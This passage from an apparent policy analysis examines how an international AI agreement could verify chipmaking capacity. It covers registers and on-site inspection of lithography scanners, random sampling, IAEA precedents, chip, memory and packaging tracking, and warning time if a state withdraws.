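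The oldest machines would probably cause most of these mismatches. Baker suggests in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors watch equipment being destroyed, so that owners can't pretend to have scrapped it. The register should also record each scanner's condition, since its owner may have upgraded it after delivery.

### Checking it on site

A vendor's list would not be enough for governments that distrust each other. US officials doubted ASML's EUV count, even though ASML is based in an allied country and can monitor the machines remotely. They told reporters that ASML had shipped EUV-related equipment to China, but they produced no documents, and ASML denied it. If US officials doubt an allied company's list of 314 machines, rival governments will want their own inspectors to check a list of about 1,500.

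The immersion fleet is almost five times as large as the EUV fleet now in use. It probably has a few dozen owners, including makers of memory and car chips, compared with a handful for EUV. If the average site has ten scanners, the immersion fleet occupies about 150 sites and the EUV fleet about 30. The average for immersion may well be higher, which would mean fewer sites to visit. SMIC's first 7nm fab, for example, was expected to have 15 immersion scanners.

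The table gives a rough estimate of the effort, assuming that a visiting inspector spends 100 days a year on site, an inspector stationed at a fab works 200 eight-hour shifts a year, and each costs $300,000 a year, including travel and support.

| Work | Assumed effort | Inspectors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full count | 4 inspectors for 5 days at each of 150 sites | 30 | $9 million |
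| Later checks of location | 2 inspectors for 2 days, twice a year, at each site | 12 | $4 million |
| Constant presence at 30 fabs | 2 inspectors on duty day and night | 330 | $100 million |
| Constant presence at all 150 sites | 2 inspectors on duty day and night | 1,640 | $490 million |

Even the first full count of immersion scanners would cost much less than a single scanner. Most of the cost of monitoring the fleet would come from watching how fabs use the machines.

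Inspectors could try to save effort by checking a random sample. Baker gives a formula for this, which he applies to AI chips:

*items to check = log(1 − chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − share of items in violation)*

Suppose China declares 350 scanners and 20 of them are not where they should be. Checking about 40 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But two to four scanners are enough for Huawei's planned AI chips, and if only four are missing, inspectors have to check about 200. Checking them all makes more sense. This is practical because a fab has few scanners and they are very large, whereas it would be impractical for millions of AI chips.

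The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs a bigger system of this kind. States declare their nuclear material, most of which is for producing energy, and the agency checks at about 700 facilities that none has gone to weapons. Baker reports 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, along with checks on 25,000 tamper-evident seals. A full stocktake at a large nuclear site can take ten inspectors up to two weeks. Visiting 150 chip sites twice a year would mean 300 inspections, about a tenth of the IAEA's number.

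The IAEA's record at declared sites is very good. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under its standard safeguards. However, the same system repeatedly missed facilities that states had not declared. The agency investigated sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four states. In three of them, it learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it was using special powers the UN Security Council granted after the Gulf War. Many states have since accepted stricter rules, under which inspectors can arrive with two hours' notice instead of 24.

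A scanner register would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. Inspectors would almost certainly notice if a declared scanner disappeared, but they could easily miss an undeclared one. Baker would have them search known fabs for undeclared machines and compare each building with its floor plan to find hidden rooms. To find secret fabs, he relies on satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious places.

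Governments could accept all of this in stages. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the IAEA's work began with research reactors. The parties could start by registering EUV scanners, for which ASML already has a list, and add immersion scanners later.

### Moves and resales

EUV scanners are hard to move without ASML's knowledge. The company told Washington that it can detect any "loss of connectivity" and that customers need its help to relocate a machine. It has made no such claim about immersion scanners. Lithos Graphien expects that ASML could send new software to immersion scanners remotely, so they may have a connection, but one used for occasional updates doesn't necessarily allow constant monitoring.

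ASML's on-site staff are a better safeguard at present. ChinaTalk reports that the company keeps full-time staff at fabs to maintain and calibrate its machines, and they would notice if one went missing. But ASML depends on the fabs' goodwill, so an agreement would have to require it to report what its staff see.

Used scanners keep their value, and owners can sell them abroad. A register could require the seller to report a sale before the machine leaves and the buyer to confirm its arrival. Scher and Thiergart propose such a record, called a chain of custody, for the AI chip supply chain. They consider it moderately feasible to track the supply chain's raw materials, parts and EUV scanners, and expect the system to take one to three years to set up. Baker suggests a minimum holding period for chips, which would also suit scanners. If owners had to keep each machine for a set time after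 it arrived, they couldn't explain every missing one by saying they had just sold it.

Customs records would show some exports but not moves within a country. Domestic moves matter more in China, where one company could gather scanners from many others. Seals on the scanners' mountings and cameras at fab exits could detect these moves. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA increasingly adds round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections.

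Vendors are most likely to lose control of old machines. A reader commenting on Lithos Graphien's article cites a September 2024 news report that Russia still gets spare parts for its older ASML machines, apparently mostly through China.

If a fab such as Hua Hong started making advanced chips on scanners it already had, the register would show nothing unusual.

### Telling 7nm-class chips from 28nm chips

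Nuclear inspections are a less helpful model here. A state normally has to remove the fuel from a declared power station to make a bomb from it, but a scanner can switch from 28nm to 7nm-class chips without being moved.

Chemical plants are a closer comparison, because some toxic chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects such plants. Inspectors tour the plant, draw up a detailed plan, examine the site and then go through its records. They spend more time at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals.

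Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for fabs, with inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. The inspectors would check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year, given enough political will. But their proposal is for the fabs that make the most advanced chips, of which they count fewer than 20. To monitor immersion scanners, inspectors would first have to work out which of some 150 sites were making such chips.

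The simplest clue is the number of exposures per wafer. An immersion scanner can print nearly every layer of a 28nm chip in one exposure, while a 7nm-class chip made without EUV may need 90 immersion exposures in all. Inspectors could estimate this number by dividing the exposures a fab's scanners make each month by the number of blank wafers the fab uses. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines and monitoring the fab's purchases, which would provide both figures.

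This works well if a fab switches over completely, but less well if it mixes products. Suppose a large fab makes 100,000 wafers a month at 28nm, with 15 immersion exposures each (an illustrative number), and secretly adds some 7nm-class wafers with 90 exposures each.

| Secret 7nm-class wafers a month | Total exposures | Average per wafer | Increase in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 million | 15.0 | none |
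| 2,000 | 1.68 million | 16.5 | 10% |
| 5,100 (Huawei's 2026 target) | 1.96 million | 18.6 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 3.30 million | 27.5 | 83% |

A fab could attribute a 10% increase to test wafers, reprinted layers, or a more complicated product, but an 83% increase would be much harder to explain. In a smaller fab that made 20,000 ordinary wafers a month, Huawei's 5,100 would double the average. Memory fabs also use multipatterning, so inspectors would need a separate benchmark for each type of product. From the two monthly totals, rivals could learn how much a fab makes but little about its manufacturing process.

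Inspectors can learn more from masks, but looking only for fine patterns can mislead them, because the mask for the initial lines in self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) is coarse. SMIC appears to start from a pitch of 128 nm for its transistor fins, which is wider than the tightest wiring pitch on a 28nm chip. The extra masks that cut the lines and the total number of masks for each product are better clues.

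A mask carries part of the chip's design, which usually belongs to the fab's customer, and few customers would let foreign inspectors examine it. Inspectors could instead count the masks without looking at the patterns. They could also compare the count with the scanners' logs to see whether the fab had used an undeclared mask.

A fab's process records would show directly whether it uses SAQP, because they trace each batch of wafers through every machine. The sign would be a repeated sequence of depositing a film, etching it and removing the cores. The records also contain the temperatures, gases and timings of each step, which are probably a chipmaker's most valuable secret, but the fab could hide these and show only the order of the steps. Since the fab writes the records itself, inspectors would have to check some of them against the machines.

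Examining the wafers themselves may be the best compromise. An inspector could pick wafers at random and measure the pitch of their lines under an electron microscope. If one wafer in 20 is 7nm-class, roughly the share in the Huawei example, Baker's formula gives a 90% chance of finding at least one after checking 45. The size of the chips would also help show whether they were for phones or AI.

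Wafer sampling exposes fewer secrets than it may seem to, at least for chips that will go on sale, because companies like TechInsights already buy such chips and cut them open. The method fails if managers can keep some wafers out of the sample, and a fab would always have many unfinished ones to hide because advanced wafers spend weeks or months in production. Inspectors would therefore need access to every place where the fab stores or processes wafers, which is a lot to ask of a company worried about espionage.

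The extra deposition, etching and measuring machines that multipatterning requires are weaker evidence. Listing them reveals little confidential information, but most could plausibly be meant for 28nm chips, and memory makers buy many of them. An unusually large number would be a good reason to inspect a fab more closely but wouldn't prove a violation.

Lithos Graphien suggests making scanners less accurate instead. Many of ASML's improvements in overlay came from software, so a remote update could worsen a restricted machine's overlay to 2.5 nm without slowing the machine down. ASML could reverse the change if the rules were relaxed or the machine went to a permitted buyer. One reader objected that Chinese engineers could restore the original performance themselves. Inspectors could test for that with a trial wafer, but a fab could also make up for some of the lost accuracy by measuring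 and reprinting more often. The update would make 7nm-class production slower and more wasteful, but might not prevent it.

### The dispute over maintenance

ASML still services immersion scanners in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute wants governments to restrict this servicing, and the MATCH Act would do so. The restrictions are meant to make scanners wear out if they were shipped before export controls could block them.

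Experts disagree about how fast that would happen. ChinaTalk reports that some expect the machines to stop working within a year. Lithos Graphien expects it to take longer, because immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer without a new part. Each scanner would still become useless eventually, though Chinese fabs could delay that by stockpiling parts before a ban.

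Chinese fabs could also keep much of the expertise. ASML hires its field engineers in China locally, and many others in the industry work for subcontractors, so the fabs could hire the same people if ASML left. Parts would be a bigger problem. The laser that produces a scanner's light wears out, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to fill the gap, and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of many other parts. ChinaTalk doubts anyone knows how this would turn out. It doesn't expect Chinese fabs to stop suddenly, but thinks that losing ASML's scanners could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

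@lithos_graphein believes that ending service would be a disaster for the countries that impose it. Chinese engineers would be free to take apart about 350 scanners and could get the data the machines generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and even the fabs that run them can't see. The state-owned scanner maker Aishengna would benefit most. Fouquet also warns that a complete ban on DUV sales would speed up Chinese development, but he has a commercial interest in those sales.

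Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies can copy complex equipment. SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* quotes a claim that a Chinese version of an etching machine from the American company Lam is so close to the original that the two can share spare parts. Scanners are harder to copy. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that having a machine helps engineers understand its parts but doesn't teach them how to make thousands of processes work together, or give them ASML's suppliers or its experience of failure. That argument is about EUV, and it applies less strongly to immersion, which is older and simpler.

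Chinese fabs have had immersion scanners for many years, but Chinese toolmakers have still not matched them, so physical access alone is evidently not enough. The machine data might help toolmakers more, but only ASML knows how much it would reveal.

Losing ASML's staff and data would seriously weaken a register, whichever side is right about copying. Inspectors would have nothing to check the owners' declarations against after the first count. An agreement could instead require ASML, Nikon and their parts suppliers to service only registered scanners whose owners admit inspectors. An owner who hid a scanner could probably run it for months, but would then have to find parts on the black market. This arrangement would keep ASML in the fabs, but it would become less effective as Chinese companies learned to make the parts themselves.

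### Scanners that no foreign vendor built

Aishengna's scanners will not appear in ASML's or Nikon's records, and Aishengna may increase its output quickly. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that China's third state chip fund has made chipmaking equipment a priority.

China would have to declare these machines itself, and inspectors would need another way to check the number. As long as one company makes them all, inspectors could count the machines at its factory exits. Baker suggests this for suppliers of chipmaking equipment, and the START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for continuous monitoring of certain sites. Inspectors could also compare the factory's output with its purchases of lenses, lasers and other specialized parts, some of which come from Japan.

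A second, secret factory would be much harder to find. The parties would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, as the IAEA does for secret nuclear sites. Scanners are useless without the rest of a production line, so any from such a factory would probably end up in an existing fab, where inspectors would have a fair chance of finding them. But inspectors would have to look for machines that aren't on any list, including ASML's.

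## Could other controls make scanner registration unnecessary?

After an immersion scanner patterns a wafer, someone still has to finish the wafer, cut it into dies, join the dies to memory and install the accelerators in a data centre. The parties to an agreement with an EUV cap could leave immersion scanners unregistered and check for chips made without EUV at one of these later steps. That might work about as well as a scanner register while every party stays in the agreement, but it gives much less protection against a party that leaves.

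### Tracking finished chips

Inspectors would track chips by recording each accelerator at the fab and following it through testing, packaging and installation in a data centre they can visit. The method works the same way whether or not the fab used EUV.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the task into three problems:

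- **Escape:** preventing forbidden uses of chips in monitored data centres.
- **Acquisition:** making sure that all new chips go to monitored data centres.
- **Hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

An unrecorded chip made without EUV begins as a failure to control acquisition and ends up as hidden capacity.

The size of a dangerous cluster is likely to shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working despite this trend, because inspectors follow every chip individually. Stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls, but tracking does not stop working below any particular cluster size.

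They expect controls on factories to weaken. A secret fab for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build today, but a fab supplying only a small cluster would be easier to hide. They don't consider this urgent, because they expect small secret data centres to become impossible to find before small secret fabs do. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls on factories.

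This analysis relies on a concentrated supply chain. Besides ASML's EUV monopoly, Koopmanschap and Barten point to TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging, and to the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese accelerator made without EUV can bypass nearly all of this supply chain.

Their case for chip tracking still holds if inspectors know every place that makes AI chips. Those places are harder to identify if inspectors can't rely on the presence of EUV scanners, since some 150 sites may have immersion scanners. Scher and Thiergart, who also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, acknowledge that the success of tracking depends on whether other ways of producing chips become viable.

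Koopmanschap and Barten's reassurance about factories is less convincing. A declared fab could spare the two to four immersion scanners needed to meet Huawei's 2026 target, so a government wouldn't have to build a secret one. The weakness they expect in the future therefore already exists, which makes their suggestion about tracking equipment more urgent than they imply.

Very small leaks would probably escape both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities with the power of up to 100,000. Supplying 100,000 H100s' worth of A100-class chips over a year, at SMIC's reported yield, would take about 1,000 wafers a month. One immersion scanner could print them all without leaving its declared location, so a register probably wouldn't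 reveal the leak.

Chips made without EUV are harder to hide in one respect, because they use more power for the same work. An A100 uses about 1.8 times as much as an H100, so a data centre full of A100s would reach 10 megawatts with the computing power of only about 5,500 H100s.

### Monitoring memory and packaging

Inspectors at packaging plants could compare the number of processor dies arriving with the number shipped by declared fabs. A surplus would point to an undeclared source, regardless of how that source printed its wafers.

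Memory and packaging plants are attractive places to inspect because they handle few ordinary chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. An inspector at a leading processor fab would mostly see phone and computer chips.

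However, Huawei has already found a way to use less HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, using memory from several sources.

| Processor | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | CXMT, without HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
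| Ascend 950DT | smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Inspectors at China's HBM plants would have seen the memory for only 16% of these processors. Inspectors at the three foreign makers could help stop smuggling, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile in 2026. That would still leave the 950PR, which makes up half the total and probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. Monitoring all LPDDR would bring a large part of the phone industry into an AI agreement.

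As a result, the 950PR's memory supplies data at half the rate of the 910C's. Huawei therefore designed the chip for the stage at which an AI model reads a prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. A government that cared mainly about the number of chips could accept the slower memory.

Advanced packaging is harder to avoid than HBM. Even the 950PR appears to combine two processor dies with several smaller ones in one package. Epoch AI expects packaging to provide most of the fourfold performance gain Huawei plans between the 950 and its 2028 successor, because SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%. A designer could still put one die in an ordinary package with ordinary memory, but the chip would be even slower. Inspectors who watched packaging as well as HBM would miss fewer chips, and the ones they missed would be less useful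 for AI.

### Inspecting the factories

Inspectors could instead visit the fabs that make the processors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs. It also suggests closing particular fabs and using satellites and electricity data to confirm that they stay closed. Closure might suit a fab dedicated to AI chips, but not one that has to stay open to supply carmakers.

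*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the few companies making cutting-edge chips, among which it counts SMIC, can see much of their customers' designs. It proposes using this knowledge and independent teardowns of finished chips to enforce limits on chip research. The same checks could reveal undeclared AI chips, including those made without EUV. But SMIC might not report a chip that its own government had ordered, and a teardown requires obtaining the chip first.

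Inspectors with access to the fab should be able to recognise an AI processor. Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A wafer in a processor fab has no HBM attached yet, so inspectors would have to rely on the circuits and the size of the dies.

The bigger difficulty is still deciding which fabs to inspect, because a fab could be able to make 7nm-class chips without having tried. A site with two immersion scanners could process roughly 2,500 to 4,200 7nm-class wafers a month if it did no other work. Records of etching and deposition equipment would help rule out some sites, and intelligence agencies would know of others. Even so, the obvious starting point is a list of how many immersion scanners each site has.

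Factory inspection therefore needs at least a simple form of registration. Inspectors might need only the number of scanners at each site, rather than every machine's serial number, as long as owners reported changes in that number.

### A wholly Chinese supply chain

These alternatives are least likely to work if China itself makes the processor, the memory and the package, because foreign suppliers could then neither refuse an order nor report a suspicious one.

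China's memory makers are getting closer to this. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in NVIDIA's H200. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts the yield at only 20–30%. Another Chinese company, JHICC, is developing the older HBM2 with mature manufacturing processes, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese toolmakers are developing machines to assemble HBM stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of three HBM producers is already out of date, though inspectors would still have only a small number of companies to watch.

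This supply chain's output is also small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 processors will have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output that year. This estimate is higher than Huawei's die target would suggest, and it includes processors with foreign parts. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. That percentage would rise if an agreement cut production elsewhere.

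Chip tracking, memory monitoring and factory inspection could all work in China, but only with access to Chinese plants. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But its Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block inspections of its own fabs.

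A scanner register has an advantage here because other governments could check it against ASML's records before any inspector arrived. No outside company will have similar records of the memory CXMT makes or the processors Huawei packages. The advantage will shrink as Aishengna delivers more machines.

### Warning time after a withdrawal

Warning time is the time between the other parties learning that a state is leaving the agreement and that state acquiring enough chips to do what the agreement forbade. The table gives rough judgements of how the controls compare on warning time and three other points. The number of data centres is based on an estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, that 335 to 1,325 are above 10 megawatts. Many of these have no AI chips.

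| Control | Sites | Intrusion | Burden on ordinary chips | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | hundreds of data centres, plus fabs | high | very low | months |
| HBM and packaging | probably a few dozen | moderate | low, unless it includes phone memory | months, or longer for a state without its own HBM |
| Factory inspection | fewer than 20 leading fabs, plus any that could convert | high | high | months |
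| Scanner register | about 150 | low | low | months, but with capacity known in advance |
| Surrender of scanners on leaving | about 150 | very high | severe | up to a decade |

Chip tracking provides little warning because a state that left the agreement would keep its fabs and could start production without building anything first. If all of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2026 went to AI chips, it could make the equivalent of six million H100s a year, or about 100,000 every six days. The first new wafers would take weeks or months to pass through the fab, and a shortage of HBM could slow production further.

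Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to make leaving an agreement harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's AI chips, or all new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. These measures would disable a departing state's existing chips, but a state with its own fabs could still make new chips without these controls. The warning time would therefore depend on the state's chipmaking equipment.

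Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. AI Futures Project forecasts that Chinese immersion scanners will reach large-scale 7nm production in the mid-2030s, which suggests a similar delay for a China without ASML's machines. The draft treaty, by contrast, leaves chips and fabs in place, and its optional limit on production is meant to stop any party from building up excess capacity. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chipmaking equipment during that time.

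A state probably would not surrender its immersion scanners, because doing so would also shut down much of its ordinary chip production. A government willing to abandon the agreement might refuse. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

A scanner register would let the other parties estimate in advance how many AI chips a state could make after leaving the agreement, and see whether it was gathering scanners beforehand. Records of finished chips would show only what the state had already made. However, a register could not force the state to hand over its machines or slow its production.
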